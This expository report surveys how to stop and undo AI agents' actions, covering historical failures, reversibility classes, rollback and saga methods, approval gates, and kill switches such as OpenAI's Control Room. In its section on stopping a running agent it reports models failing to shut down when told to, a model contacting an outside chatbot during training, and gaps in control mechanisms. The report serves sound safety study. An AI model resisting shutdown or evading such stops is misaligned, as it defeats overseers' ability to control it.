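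People still dispute who was to blame. The first report, in 1986, relied on Soviet accounts that blamed the crew for nearly everything. The second withdrew several of those charges, acknowledging for instance that no rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts, but it still called the crew's decisions "most ill judged". Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed some of the conditions the advisers criticised, and that the reactor should have met its own design standards. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the advisers themselves had moved much closer to his view.

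The crew had disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, and the first report claimed that it would have saved the reactor. The second report withdrew this charge, saying that the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, since it would have dropped the same rods into the same unstable core. Making a stop automatic doesn't help if the mechanism it triggers is faulty.

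So people also have to design and test how they will stop an agent, under the conditions in which they would need to stop it. Changing the mailbox password would stop the lecture group's reminder program from sending messages, but the program might keep the unsent ones in a queue. If it did, the guests would get all the missed reminders at once when the group restored the password two days later to write its apologies. A drill with an empty queue wouldn't reveal this, which is a good reason for Tsipursky's advice to withdraw permission halfway through a task.

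### A limit with nothing attached to it

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, comes closest to an agent experiment because software acting in the real world did the damage. The firm's router, which passed customers' orders to the stock exchanges, still contained an old function that nobody was meant to use. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function. According to Advisor.ca, the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

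On 1 August the router had 212 small orders to fill. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's published order records that the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want and owed about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't have. Nobody could roll back the trades, so Knight had to close these positions with further trades, which is a compensating action, and it lost over 460 million dollars.

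Knight had set thresholds for how much of its capital it would risk, and it had a tool that monitored the risk. But the tool was not connected to the part of the system that sent orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, so crossing a threshold did not stop the orders. The router kept sending them while the technical staff looked for the fault. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they passed 100 million dollars in about 40 seconds, so a limit set at that level and connected to the router would have stopped the orders before the staff began looking for the fault.

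It would also have let staff investigate while no orders were going out. Knight's staff tried to find the cause before stopping the harm, although these are separate tasks. The lecture group's rules avoid this by requiring people to freeze the machine before they look for the cause.

Knight was also subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires controls on erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charge that it had broken the rule. The SEC (2013), announcing its first case under the rule, also faulted the firm for not properly reviewing whether its controls worked. Since 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that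 can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This would have stopped Knight's next trade but would not have reversed the trades it had already made.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

| Case | Who could stop it | How fast the harm developed | What the stop achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 1971 | Zimbardo, at an outsider's urging | Over days | Ended the abuse on day 6 of 14 |
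| CAST, 1989 | The organisers, on an independent board's advice | Over months | Protected the remaining patients |
| TGN1412, 2006 | The trial's doctors | In about an hour | Nothing; all six had the drug |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The control-room crew | In seconds | Probably strengthened the surge |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Knight's staff | From the first minute | Ended the trading after 45 minutes |

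CAST was the only case in which a formal arrangement for stopping worked roughly as intended. The board could see the figures that mattered, it was independent of the people running the trial, and the harm was slow enough for a committee to act on. At least one of these conditions was missing in the other cases. Zimbardo could see all the signs of trouble but was too involved to act on them. The Chernobyl crew had a shutdown button but could not see the figure that mattered. At Knight, that information and the means of stopping were in different systems.

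Reversal played almost no part in these cases. Nobody could undo the deaths, the amputations or the explosion, and Knight could only cover its losses. This partly reflects which cases become famous, because reversible mistakes don't lead to inquiries. Still, the pattern suggests that the cases most worth worrying about are those where reversal won't be possible.

The clearest difference from most of the older fields is speed. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and an agent with a mailing tool can contact everyone in an address book before a monitoring board can meet. At that speed, people have to exercise judgement either beforehand, when they set limits or approve an action, or afterwards, when they decide whether to restart.

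Software can also be copied. After the CAST organisers withdrew a drug, the remaining pills did nothing by themselves, but an agent may have left other agents or programs running, and the group running the experiment can't count these the way it could count leftover pills.

Copying also gives researchers an advantage that the doctors and engineers in these cases did not have. In CAST, doctors learned that the drugs were dangerous by giving them to 730 people. A research group can continue a stopped run from an isolated copy 730 times and see how often the false claim comes back, without any guest reading it. The copies share the same model and simulated inbox, so the group learns less about the next agent from 730 runs than doctors learned about the next patient from 730 patients. But the runs harm no one, and the group can repeat them after each repair.

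The last difference is a reason for caution. An agent with access to the group's files may find the stopping criteria and act on what it reads, whereas a reactor or a drug can't change its behaviour in response to shutdown plans or monitoring. A criterion that has worked ten times on one agent may therefore not work on a more capable one.

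## Tests of undoing what an agent has done

When the lecture group stops its agent, the edited files, a web page, a 12-dollar purchase and thirty sent invitations remain. Engineers have three main ways to reverse changes like these, and they can also delay an action until someone has checked it. All four methods are older than AI agents.

### Restoring a saved copy

The simplest method is a snapshot. The harness copies a file, a database or a whole disk before the agent touches it, and puts the copy back if something goes wrong. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, because the copy replaces everything.

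*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the right to do so without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. The lecture group's disk copy meets all three conditions for a private guest list, but restoring the lecture's web page from a copy fails the third as soon as a visitor has read the new version.

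In a test on four small text files, restoring a snapshot taken before an edit undid the edit every time, provided nobody else had changed the file since. When someone had added a paragraph elsewhere in the file after the edit, restoring the snapshot still brought back the original text but erased the new paragraph in all four files.

A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the file before the unwanted edit, just after it, and now, then removing only the unwanted edit. It kept the later paragraph in all four files. When both edits were on the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

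An undo can therefore remove a mistake and still do damage. If the lecture group restores its day-one disk on day four, it also loses any corrections a member made to the guest list on day three. Anyone testing an undo should check both that the mistake is gone and that other people's later work survived.

### Running the steps backwards

The harness can avoid copying everything by logging the opposite of each action, such as "delete this file" after the agent creates one. To undo a run, it carries out the log entries from newest to oldest, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the harness has to delete the file before the folder.

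Logging the opposite of each action takes less storage than keeping full copies, but every logged opposite has to restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these opposites on Git, which keeps successive versions of files, and on SQLite, a small database. They used standard tools that agents can call and compared the state before the action with the state after the undo.

In the tests, undoing an ordinary Git commit (a saved version) restored everything measured. Undoing a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files but lost the markers of the pending merge. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the same undo command removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, undoing the creation of a table by deleting it also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then matched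 its state before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have counted the undo as a success.

These tests and the file tests measured real recovery, but only on a local machine with invented data. Waghmare and Sufi picked cases likely to expose problems and tried each Git and SQLite case with two sample texts. The results prove that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### Compensating in reverse order

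Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga pattern for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. According to Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *POLAR*, SagaLLM, a planning system for groups of agents, creates the compensating actions while it builds the plan.

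Suppose the lecture agent books a room, orders food and invites guests, and then the speaker cancels. The agent would write to the guests first, then cancel the food, then give up the room. This approach works only if every step has an acceptable substitute for undoing it, and if each substitute succeeds when the agent tries it. The caterer, for example, may keep a deposit or refuse to cancel. Outsiders can also see the half-finished job, because each step takes effect before the next begins.

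The group may not need to compensate for everything. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for when a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. The agent finds the earliest action that has no exact undo and conflicts with the new instructions, returns to the point just before it, and plans again from there. This removes the conflict without throwing away good work done earlier. They prove that the rule minimizes the compensation and lost work needed to remove the conflict, as long as going back further never reduces either.

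The proof does not consider compensating for only selected actions. If the first of twenty-one emails gives the wrong day for the lecture and the other twenty only ask speakers for a photograph, the rule compensates for all twenty-one. The published algorithm also goes through these actions from oldest to newest, the reverse of the order in a saga. This order could fail when a later action depends on an earlier one.

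### Holding an action in a queue

The fourth method is to delay the action. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes a software layer between the agent and every service it uses. The layer lets the agent read a file or look up a calendar immediately. It holds emails to colleagues as drafts and calendar entries as tentative until a reviewer approves them in batches. Purchases, messages to outsiders, changes to access rights and deletions without a backup each need explicit approval. The agent continues with other work while it waits.

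Cancelling a queued action leaves nothing to repair, and while the action is queued, the group can still decide whether to go ahead. Of the four methods, only this one could have kept the false co-host from reaching any guest.

The obvious drawback of review is that it takes people's time. miclchen roughly estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. That is 6 to 15 seconds each, which may be enough to spot an email to the wrong person. A reviewer would spot the false co-host in that time only if they already knew that the university isn't involved.

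A queue can also confuse the agent. If the agent treats a queued email as sent, it may send a follow-up about a message the guest never received. The harness can tell the agent which actions are pending, but then the agent has to plan for both approval and rejection. It is simpler to let the agent continue as if every action had gone through, but this causes problems if the reviewer rejects an action that many later steps depend on.

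### Two sets of classes

Choosing among these methods requires knowing which actions can be undone. Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this before language-model agents existed. In 2017, DeepMind tested whether an agent would take a longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. Other researchers trained agents to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave.

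Zhai and colleagues put every action of a language-model agent into one of four classes:

- Idempotent (I): the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- Reversible (R): another action restores the earlier state exactly.
- Compensable (K): no exact undo exists, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it would cost too much.

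The first name, "idempotent", is slightly misleading. In computing, it describes any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, which includes deleting a file. "Read-only" would be clearer.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect (R0), restorable (R1), compensable at a known and limited cost (R2), hard to recover (R3) and irreversible (R4). R3, which has no counterpart in the four-class scheme, covers recovery that needs another person or an unlimited amount of work, and it includes all changes to passwords and access rights. The two schemes differ most on messages. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending information to outsiders as irreversible.

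The table applies both sets of definitions to ten actions from the lecture experiment. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Action | Four classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | I | R0 |
| Read the guest list | I | R0 |
| Edit a private file after copying it | R | R1 |
| Save an email as a draft | R | R1 |
| Install the reminder program, before its first run | R | R1 |
| Change the mailbox password | R | R3 |
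| Buy a web address that the seller will refund for a fee | K | R2 |
| Send an invitation | K | R4 |
| Publish the lecture's web page | K | R4 |
| Delete the only copy of the guests' replies | X | R4 |

Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as

ρ = (number of tools in classes I and R) / (number of tools available)

If each of the ten actions is a separate tool, ρ is 6/10, or 0.6. Counting only R0 and R1 in the other scheme gives 0.5, because that count excludes the password. The group can raise the ratio by changing the tools. Backing up the replies before any deletion raises it to 0.7. Removing the tool that sends email instead, so that the agent can only write drafts, leaves nine tools and a ratio of 0.67.

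The ratio is a poor guide to how much of a particular run can't be undone. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions, including 30 invitations, one purchase, one published page and one deletion. Only those 33 actions, or 11%, have no exact undo. Zhai and colleagues claim that at least (1 − ρ) × n of n actions will carry an unavoidable cost, which would be 120 here. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but most agents read far more than they send. Records of live use are a better guide to how often agents do something permanent, because they count actions instead of tools.

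The ratio also gives every tool the same weight, so a false invitation counts as much as an unnecessary 12-dollar purchase, even though the invitation could damage the group's relations with a university.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Labelling a tool by whether its effects can be undone protects nobody if the label is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with help from AI, for 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible.

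Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of the 148 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. The disagreement was greatest over the label that matters most for an undo, as the draft called 31 tools restorable and he kept that label for only one. A review by one co-author who mostly approved AI suggestions can't settle which labels are right, but the disagreement is a reason not to let an agent act freely just because a published list calls its tool restorable.

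MCP tools can also carry hints from their developers, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. For 118 of 481 tools, the class implied by these hints differed from the draft label. The hints cannot express compensation, so a tool whose effects can be offset appears either safer or more dangerous than it is.

The software that assigns the classes passed all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't establish whether the rules are correct.

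Waghmare and Sufi also applied their policy to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see which actions it would have held for approval. Some of the runs included prompt injections. A simple policy that requires approval for every change would have caught 18 of the 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, and theirs would have caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, their policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple policy.

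All eleven extra catches came from reclassifying actions based on what the agent had done earlier. Opening a web page is normally harmless, but after the agent has read private data, the address it requests could carry that data to an outsider, so the policy treats the visit as irreversible. The result is promising given how few extra questions it required, but it depends on one modelling choice and one generation of model. The test used recorded runs, so it measured how actions were labelled and didn't prevent or undo any of them.

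Kang and colleagues test POLAR, a stricter approach that blocks an action unless the software first finds a way to undo or compensate for it. For each type of task, a person lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. An exact undo gets a score w between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in that list entry. A compensating action gets w × (1 − loss), so a refund with a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% loss would score 0.855. An irreversible action scores zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

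POLAR was tested on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models and 150 attempted runs per combination of model, task type and method. With POLAR, the average reward for completing the customer's task rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On the airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

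The improvements may not come from searching for ways to undo actions. In one variation, Kang and colleagues let the software accept only tools that exactly undo an action. The airline system has none, so the variation blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when something stops it from changing bookings. POLAR never carries out the undo it finds, so the experiment tested only labelling and blocking, and Kang and colleagues caution that the reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

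### Whether going back helps the agent

Other experiments let the agent go back and continue. Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, in which an agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report in 12 to 15 steps. Right after the agent's first action with no exact undo, the user changes the instructions in a way that contradicts it. In one case, an indoor dinner becomes an outdoor barbecue just after the agent has sent out the proposal for the dinner. A second model then rates the outcome from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per row:

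| What the agent does about the change | Quality | Actions thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undoes everything and starts again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Goes back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continues under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignores the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and threw away far less work. But the timing of the change nearly guaranteed this, because the conflicting action was the one the agent had just taken. In a separate simulation without a real language model, the change came after the agent had finished all its compensable and irreversible actions. Going back to the earliest conflict then threw away 2.10 actions, compared with 7.67 for starting again, so the advantage shrank from about fifteenfold to less than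 fourfold.

The benefit also depends on the model, because an agent that can't make a good new plan gains little from going back to a well-chosen point. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 runs per method, going back to the earliest conflict scored 2.07, ignoring the change scored 2.08 and starting again scored 2.48.

Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how well any agent can adapt, and they tested this by varying the share of tools that were reversible. The quality gap between going back and knowing the instructions from the start was 0.19 points when every tool was reversible, 0.77 when the share was 0.75, and 0.44 when it was 0.25. Quality was therefore worse when agents had something to compensate for, but the gap didn't widen steadily as the share fell. The tools were also simulated, so StreamBench tests how agents plan around an undo, but can't show whether the undo would work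 on a real mailbox.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restored the agent's whole environment within benchmark tasks. Their harness saves a checkpoint before every action. The same language model, given different instructions, acts as a reviewer and decides whether the current attempt is worth continuing. It does this when the agent asks to go back, or after a number of steps that shrinks if the attempt seems to be going badly. If the reviewer decides against continuing, the harness restores the latest checkpoint that seems to avoid the problem, and keeps separate notes on what the agent learned from the failure.

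The tests covered three models on household tasks, science experiments in a text-based world, and questions that require tools. With DeepSeek-V3, the full method, which combines going back with keeping notes, averaged 69.4% success, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary agent that never goes back. On the science tasks, the full method succeeded in 76.8% of cases, notes alone in 70.5%, going back alone in 69.4%, and the ordinary agent in 67.9%, so most of the gain came from combining notes with going back.

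Going back more often can lower an agent's success rate. GA-Rollback, an earlier method in the same comparison, went back about three times per science task with DeepSeek-V3 and succeeded on only 53.5% of the tasks, well below the ordinary agent's rate. The method of Yu and colleagues went back less than once per task on average.

The recovery was real, but it took place in closed worlds where the harness can restore nearly everything that matters. The score measured task success, which doesn't show whether each restoration was complete. An agent with notes on its failed attempt is also more likely to succeed on the second, but the second attempt is then no longer an independent repeat of the experiment. Researchers measuring how often an agent makes a false claim would have to delete the notes between runs.

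The notes also present earlier progress as no longer valid, which is correct when the environment has actually returned to its earlier state. Invitations that have already been sent, however, should still be treated as sent. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them.

STRATUS, from IBM Research and the University of Illinois, applies rollback to agents that repair cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it groups actions into limited batches, and an undo agent keeps a list of everything the system has done. STRATUS keeps or reverses each batch based on a measure of the fault's severity. miclchen adds that it rejects irreversible destructive actions before they run, and that it performed significantly better on tests of repairing cloud failures than versions without such batches. The approach suits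 faults that show up in a measurement. The lecture agent's false claim wouldn't have worsened any such measurement, so a system of this type would have kept the batch.

### What an undo can't reach

Deleting a message doesn't make people who have read it forget it. miclchen gives the example of an agent that puts a job candidate's salary details in a calendar invitation. Cancelling the invitation removes it from the calendar, but the candidate may have read it by then. Deleting a message can also draw attention to it. Waghmare and Sufi find it harder to judge notifications that a service sends as a side effect, such as an alert that someone has edited a shared document. They ignore such alerts when they choose a class, but accept that another reviewer might count them.

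A refund returns the money but doesn't restore the earlier situation. In the airline system that Kang and colleagues used, an agent that cancels a booking and rebooks gets a new reservation number, and changing a flight can mean paying a price difference. Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible. The lecture group can afford to lose 12 dollars, but it shouldn't count on getting the money back just because it can reset its own spending record.

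Other systems may act on a change before anyone reverses it. Suppose the agent enters thirty guests in a shared calendar, and a caterer's software reads the entry and orders thirty meals. If the group deletes the entry an hour later, the meals are still on order, and no snapshot of the group's machine includes the caterer's records. To undo the change fully, somebody has to find out which systems read the calendar during that hour and correct each of them.

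Whether an action can be undone also depends on where the agent performs it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain input box, but the tested version of Safari lost it unless the page had saved it. All three browsers lost text from a richer editor without a save function. Closing a tab is therefore reversible only in some cases, so the group has to test the undo on the browser and page its agent will use.

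Finally, an action can become permanent just because time passes. miclchen notes that Gmail lets people take back an email for 30 seconds and that Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. If the lecture group's backups last three days, a file that the agent deletes on day 3, just after the group's meeting, is permanently lost by day 6, before the group meets again on day 7. The group needs backups that last longer than the longest gap between its checks, which is four days here, with enough extra time to restore files.

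## Tests of stopping a running agent

Good backups limit the harm from an agent's mistakes, but the repairs needed keep adding up until the agent stops. The lecture group could stop its agent in several places, and what keeps running depends on which one it uses.

### Where a stop can act

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message such as "stop now", but this works only if the model responds by ending its work. Every other method changes something outside the model. The group can halt the harness, revoke the agent's credentials, block its network connection, or cut off its access to the model. Because the group rents the model from a company, it would cut off access by canceling the key that the harness uses to request answers.

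| Where the stop acts | Needs the agent's cooperation? | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | Yes | Everything, if the model misreads or ignores it |
| The harness | No | Programs the agent has started, such as the daily reminder |
| Credentials | No | The agent itself, and any work that doesn't need those accounts |
| The network | No | Programs on the agent's machine, and jobs it has set up on other computers |
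| Model output | No | The harness, and every program that works without a model |

The four "no" entries assume that the agent can't change the mechanism. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unrestricted shell access, so they could have reached a stop switch on their own machines. The lecture group should keep its switch on a computer the agent can't access.

OpenAI built a stop of the second type for a long-running model it used internally. A monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if something looks wrong, and alerts the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But OpenAI already knew about these cases,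 and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to spot.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants a further layer of safety controls built into chips and servers. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his argument that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath it is secure and that people can still pull the plug. His proposal, which he made in a conference speech, includes kill switches in the clusters of machines that run models. It has no test results yet.

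Mint's *Dodgy aides* reports that several AI models failed to shut down when explicitly told to in a test by Palisade Research. A stop should therefore not rely on the agent's consent. The lecture group can still send its message, because a cooperative agent might use the warning to leave its work in order, but the group should halt the harness whatever the agent replies. Even that may not stop a much more capable agent. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

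### OpenAI's Control Room

The largest stop system that a developer has described in public works by cutting off model output. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, says the system connects every research job that requests output from a model, including the agent runs OpenAI uses to train and evaluate models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

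1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code gets an identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, which runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, then generates the output.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
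5. The engine refuses the job's later requests.

Every job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.

The job's own code keeps running after the stop and can still request output, but it no longer receives any. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI accepts this because research code is decentralised and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The software that serves model output has fewer, more uniform paths, so OpenAI can check every request there, and a researcher can't disable the stop by forgetting a line in an experiment.

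Control Room stops the model but may not stop the agent. If the lecture agent ran under such a system, its daily reminders would still go out.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as defining the delay as the time from when Control Room receives the instruction until "further progress is no longer possible", which is at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't have to check every request anew. A stored permission can therefore remain in effect for a few seconds after the stop. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

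Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the engines reject all requests while the service is unavailable. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to the remaining research within days. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt all the research that depends on it. This is easier to accept for experiments than for a product with paying customers, and OpenAI's public services have their own systems for taking down a model.

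The engines can refuse only the requests that reach them. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. But in September one of its models contacted an outside chatbot during training, and Control Room cannot block requests to a chatbot that another company runs. A network block would stop those requests, which is a reason to use both methods.

The evidence that Control Room works, including the 35-second figure, comes from OpenAI alone. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the mechanism is simple, but outsiders can't tell how the system performs under heavy load or during an attack.

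### An emergency stop in a chemistry laboratory

A small laboratory can use the same idea. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. People had prepared 28 small wells, most holding a reaction with a different chemical or dose, to find out which produced the largest amount of an orange dye. After reading each result, the agent chose which well to measure next.

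A background program watches for finished measurements and wakes the agent when one arrives, so an interrupted agent will start again as soon as the next result comes in. The laboratory has a *Stop* button, which cancels only the agent's current turn, and a separate emergency stop. The emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act, refuses new measurements, and blocks wake-ups until a person releases it. It lets a measurement already running on the instrument finish.

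The requirement for a deliberate release matters because a stopped system can be restarted by accident. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes how Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because users had manipulated it into producing offensive content. A week later, somebody accidentally switched it back on.

Software checks refused or deferred 12 requests during the laboratory's physical campaign, in which the agent made 465 tool calls. One refusal came when the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it to act. Three others broke up a loop in which the agent repeated an identical request. These checks worked on a real instrument, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody used the emergency stop or the *Stop* button during the campaign. The emergency stop is a sensible design but has not yet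 had a physical test, which a drill could easily provide.

The campaign also exposed a weakness in the interface, which had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, and the new limit of 30 was written directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. This caused no harm, but staff who regularly need to bypass a safeguard to do ordinary work may get used to doing so.

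### How many actions fit into the delay

A simple formula shows how much an agent can do before a stop works:

actions before the stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

An agent taking 20 actions a minute can take 600 during a 30-minute decision and about 12 during Control Room's 35-second cut-off. If OpenAI uses both half-hours in its rule for alarms in full, the agent can take about 1,212 actions by the end of the cut-off. Eliminating Control Room's delay would prevent about 12 of them, or 1%. OpenAI could prevent far more by noticing and deciding faster, which is possible where a monitor sends the stop instruction automatically.

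People can also pause the agent first and discuss the problem afterwards, as the lecture group does, so that the time spent deciding doesn't add to the delay. The delay then depends only on how long a person or the software takes to notice the problem. If a problem that the software can't detect begins just after the duty member leaves at 6 p.m., the agent has 15 hours until she returns at 9 a.m., enough for 18,000 actions at the same rate. The mail server holds outgoing messages overnight, so the emails among those actions wouldn't reach anyone.

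The acceptable delay in stopping an agent depends on how fast it acts. In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, which lasted nearly eight and a half hours, the laboratory agent submitted 13 measurements, or one every 39 minutes. An hour's delay in stopping it would have let through one or two more measurements. At the speed of Knight Capital's router, a cut-off as fast as Control Room's would still have let through about 52,000 trades.

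If 1,200 agents each take 20 actions a minute, together they take 14,000 actions during a 35-second delay. The formula also counts every action equally, whether it reads a file or empties an account. In the earlier 300-action run, 11% of the actions had no exact undo. At that share, one agent taking 20 actions a minute would take about 66 such actions during a 30-minute decision, and one or two before a 35-second cut-off.

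### Ending a run compared with refusing an action

When an agent proposes a risky action, software can refuse it and let the agent try something else instead of ending the run. This preserves useful work but also gives the agent another chance to do harm.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured the difference between stopping an agent and refusing a single action. Their agents worked on computer tasks in an isolated test environment. A second model scored the risk of each action, and a gate compared the score with a threshold. A stopping gate ended the run at the first action above the threshold, while a retry gate refused the action and let the agent continue. The study counted harm when the agent carried out an action that a fixed automatic check judged to break a written policy.

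The researchers logged about 49,000 runs in 16 batches, and had registered nine of the batches in advance. For the main comparison, they recorded 7,200 runs with a gate that let everything through. They used these runs to predict the effects of a lenient and a strict retry gate, then ran both gates live.

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one blocked action | 0% | 14% | 41% |
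| Harmful runs if the agent may retry, measured live | 34.5% | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Harmful runs if the first block ends the run, calculated | 34.5% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

Out of 1,000 runs, the lenient gate prevents harm in about 57 if it only refuses actions and in 100 if it ends the run. For the strict gate, the numbers are about 180 and 244. Refusing actions is less effective because some agents did harm after a refusal. It prevents harm in roughly 57% to 73% as many runs as ending the run does.

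The log of ungated runs contained no refusals, so it couldn't show what an agent does after one. Zhao and colleagues had saved a copy of the test environment before every high-scoring action, so they restored these copies and ran only the steps that followed. From these partial runs, they predicted harm in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs, within the 1.5-percentage-point margin they had set beforehand. A group that saves such copies can compare several stopping rules without repeating every run in full.

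Stopping also loses work. Zhao and colleagues counted a stopped run as a failed task, so ending runs at the first block would lose at most 14% of tasks with the lenient gate and 41% with the strict one. The true loss would be smaller, because some of those tasks would have failed anyway. To approve a retry gate, they required 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. Only the strict gate passed.

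The best choice depends on how bad a harmful run is compared with an interrupted one. With the lenient gate, 140 stops per 1,000 runs prevent 100 harmful runs, so stopping is worthwhile if a harmful run is more than 1.4 times as bad as an interrupted one. Moving to the strict gate adds 270 stops and prevents another 144 harmful runs, which is worthwhile above a ratio of about 1.9. In the earlier worked example, the harm was ten times the value of a harmless run, and at that ratio the strict gate is clearly better.

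These figures also assume that a stop causes no harm of its own, which Zhao and colleagues say they did not test. This is reasonable in a test environment where nobody is waiting for the result, but less so for an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting. The lenient gate's calculated rate of harm is just below the 25% ceiling, and would exceed it if only 6 of the gate's 140 stops caused harm in runs that were otherwise harmless. The strict gate could have about 150 such cases and stay within the ceiling.

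Anyone who wants to repeat these calculations needs to log when harm occurred. If a gate would have stopped a run halfway, but the log records only that the run included a policy violation, nobody can tell whether stopping would have prevented the violation. In a test on 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could show that a stopping gate kept harm below 6.4% when the log included the timing, but only below 15.9% when it didn't. The lecture group should therefore record the time of each false email.

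Telling an agent about the gate can change the results. When Zhao and colleagues announced it in the instructions, the agent aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the earlier logs. All the agents came from one family of fairly small models, and none was trying to evade oversight. The percentages probably won't hold for a more capable agent, but the extra harm after a refusal is likely to be a problem with other agents too.

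### Recording a safe stop as its own result

Counting a stopped run as a failed task makes sense when measuring how much work an agent gets done, but it hides differences that matter for safety. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks and break a limit in another 10. In the remaining 30, the first agent reports that it can't do the task and stops, while the second keeps trying until its budget runs out. If all 30 count as failures, the agents get the same score, even though the second would probably break more limits with a larger budget.

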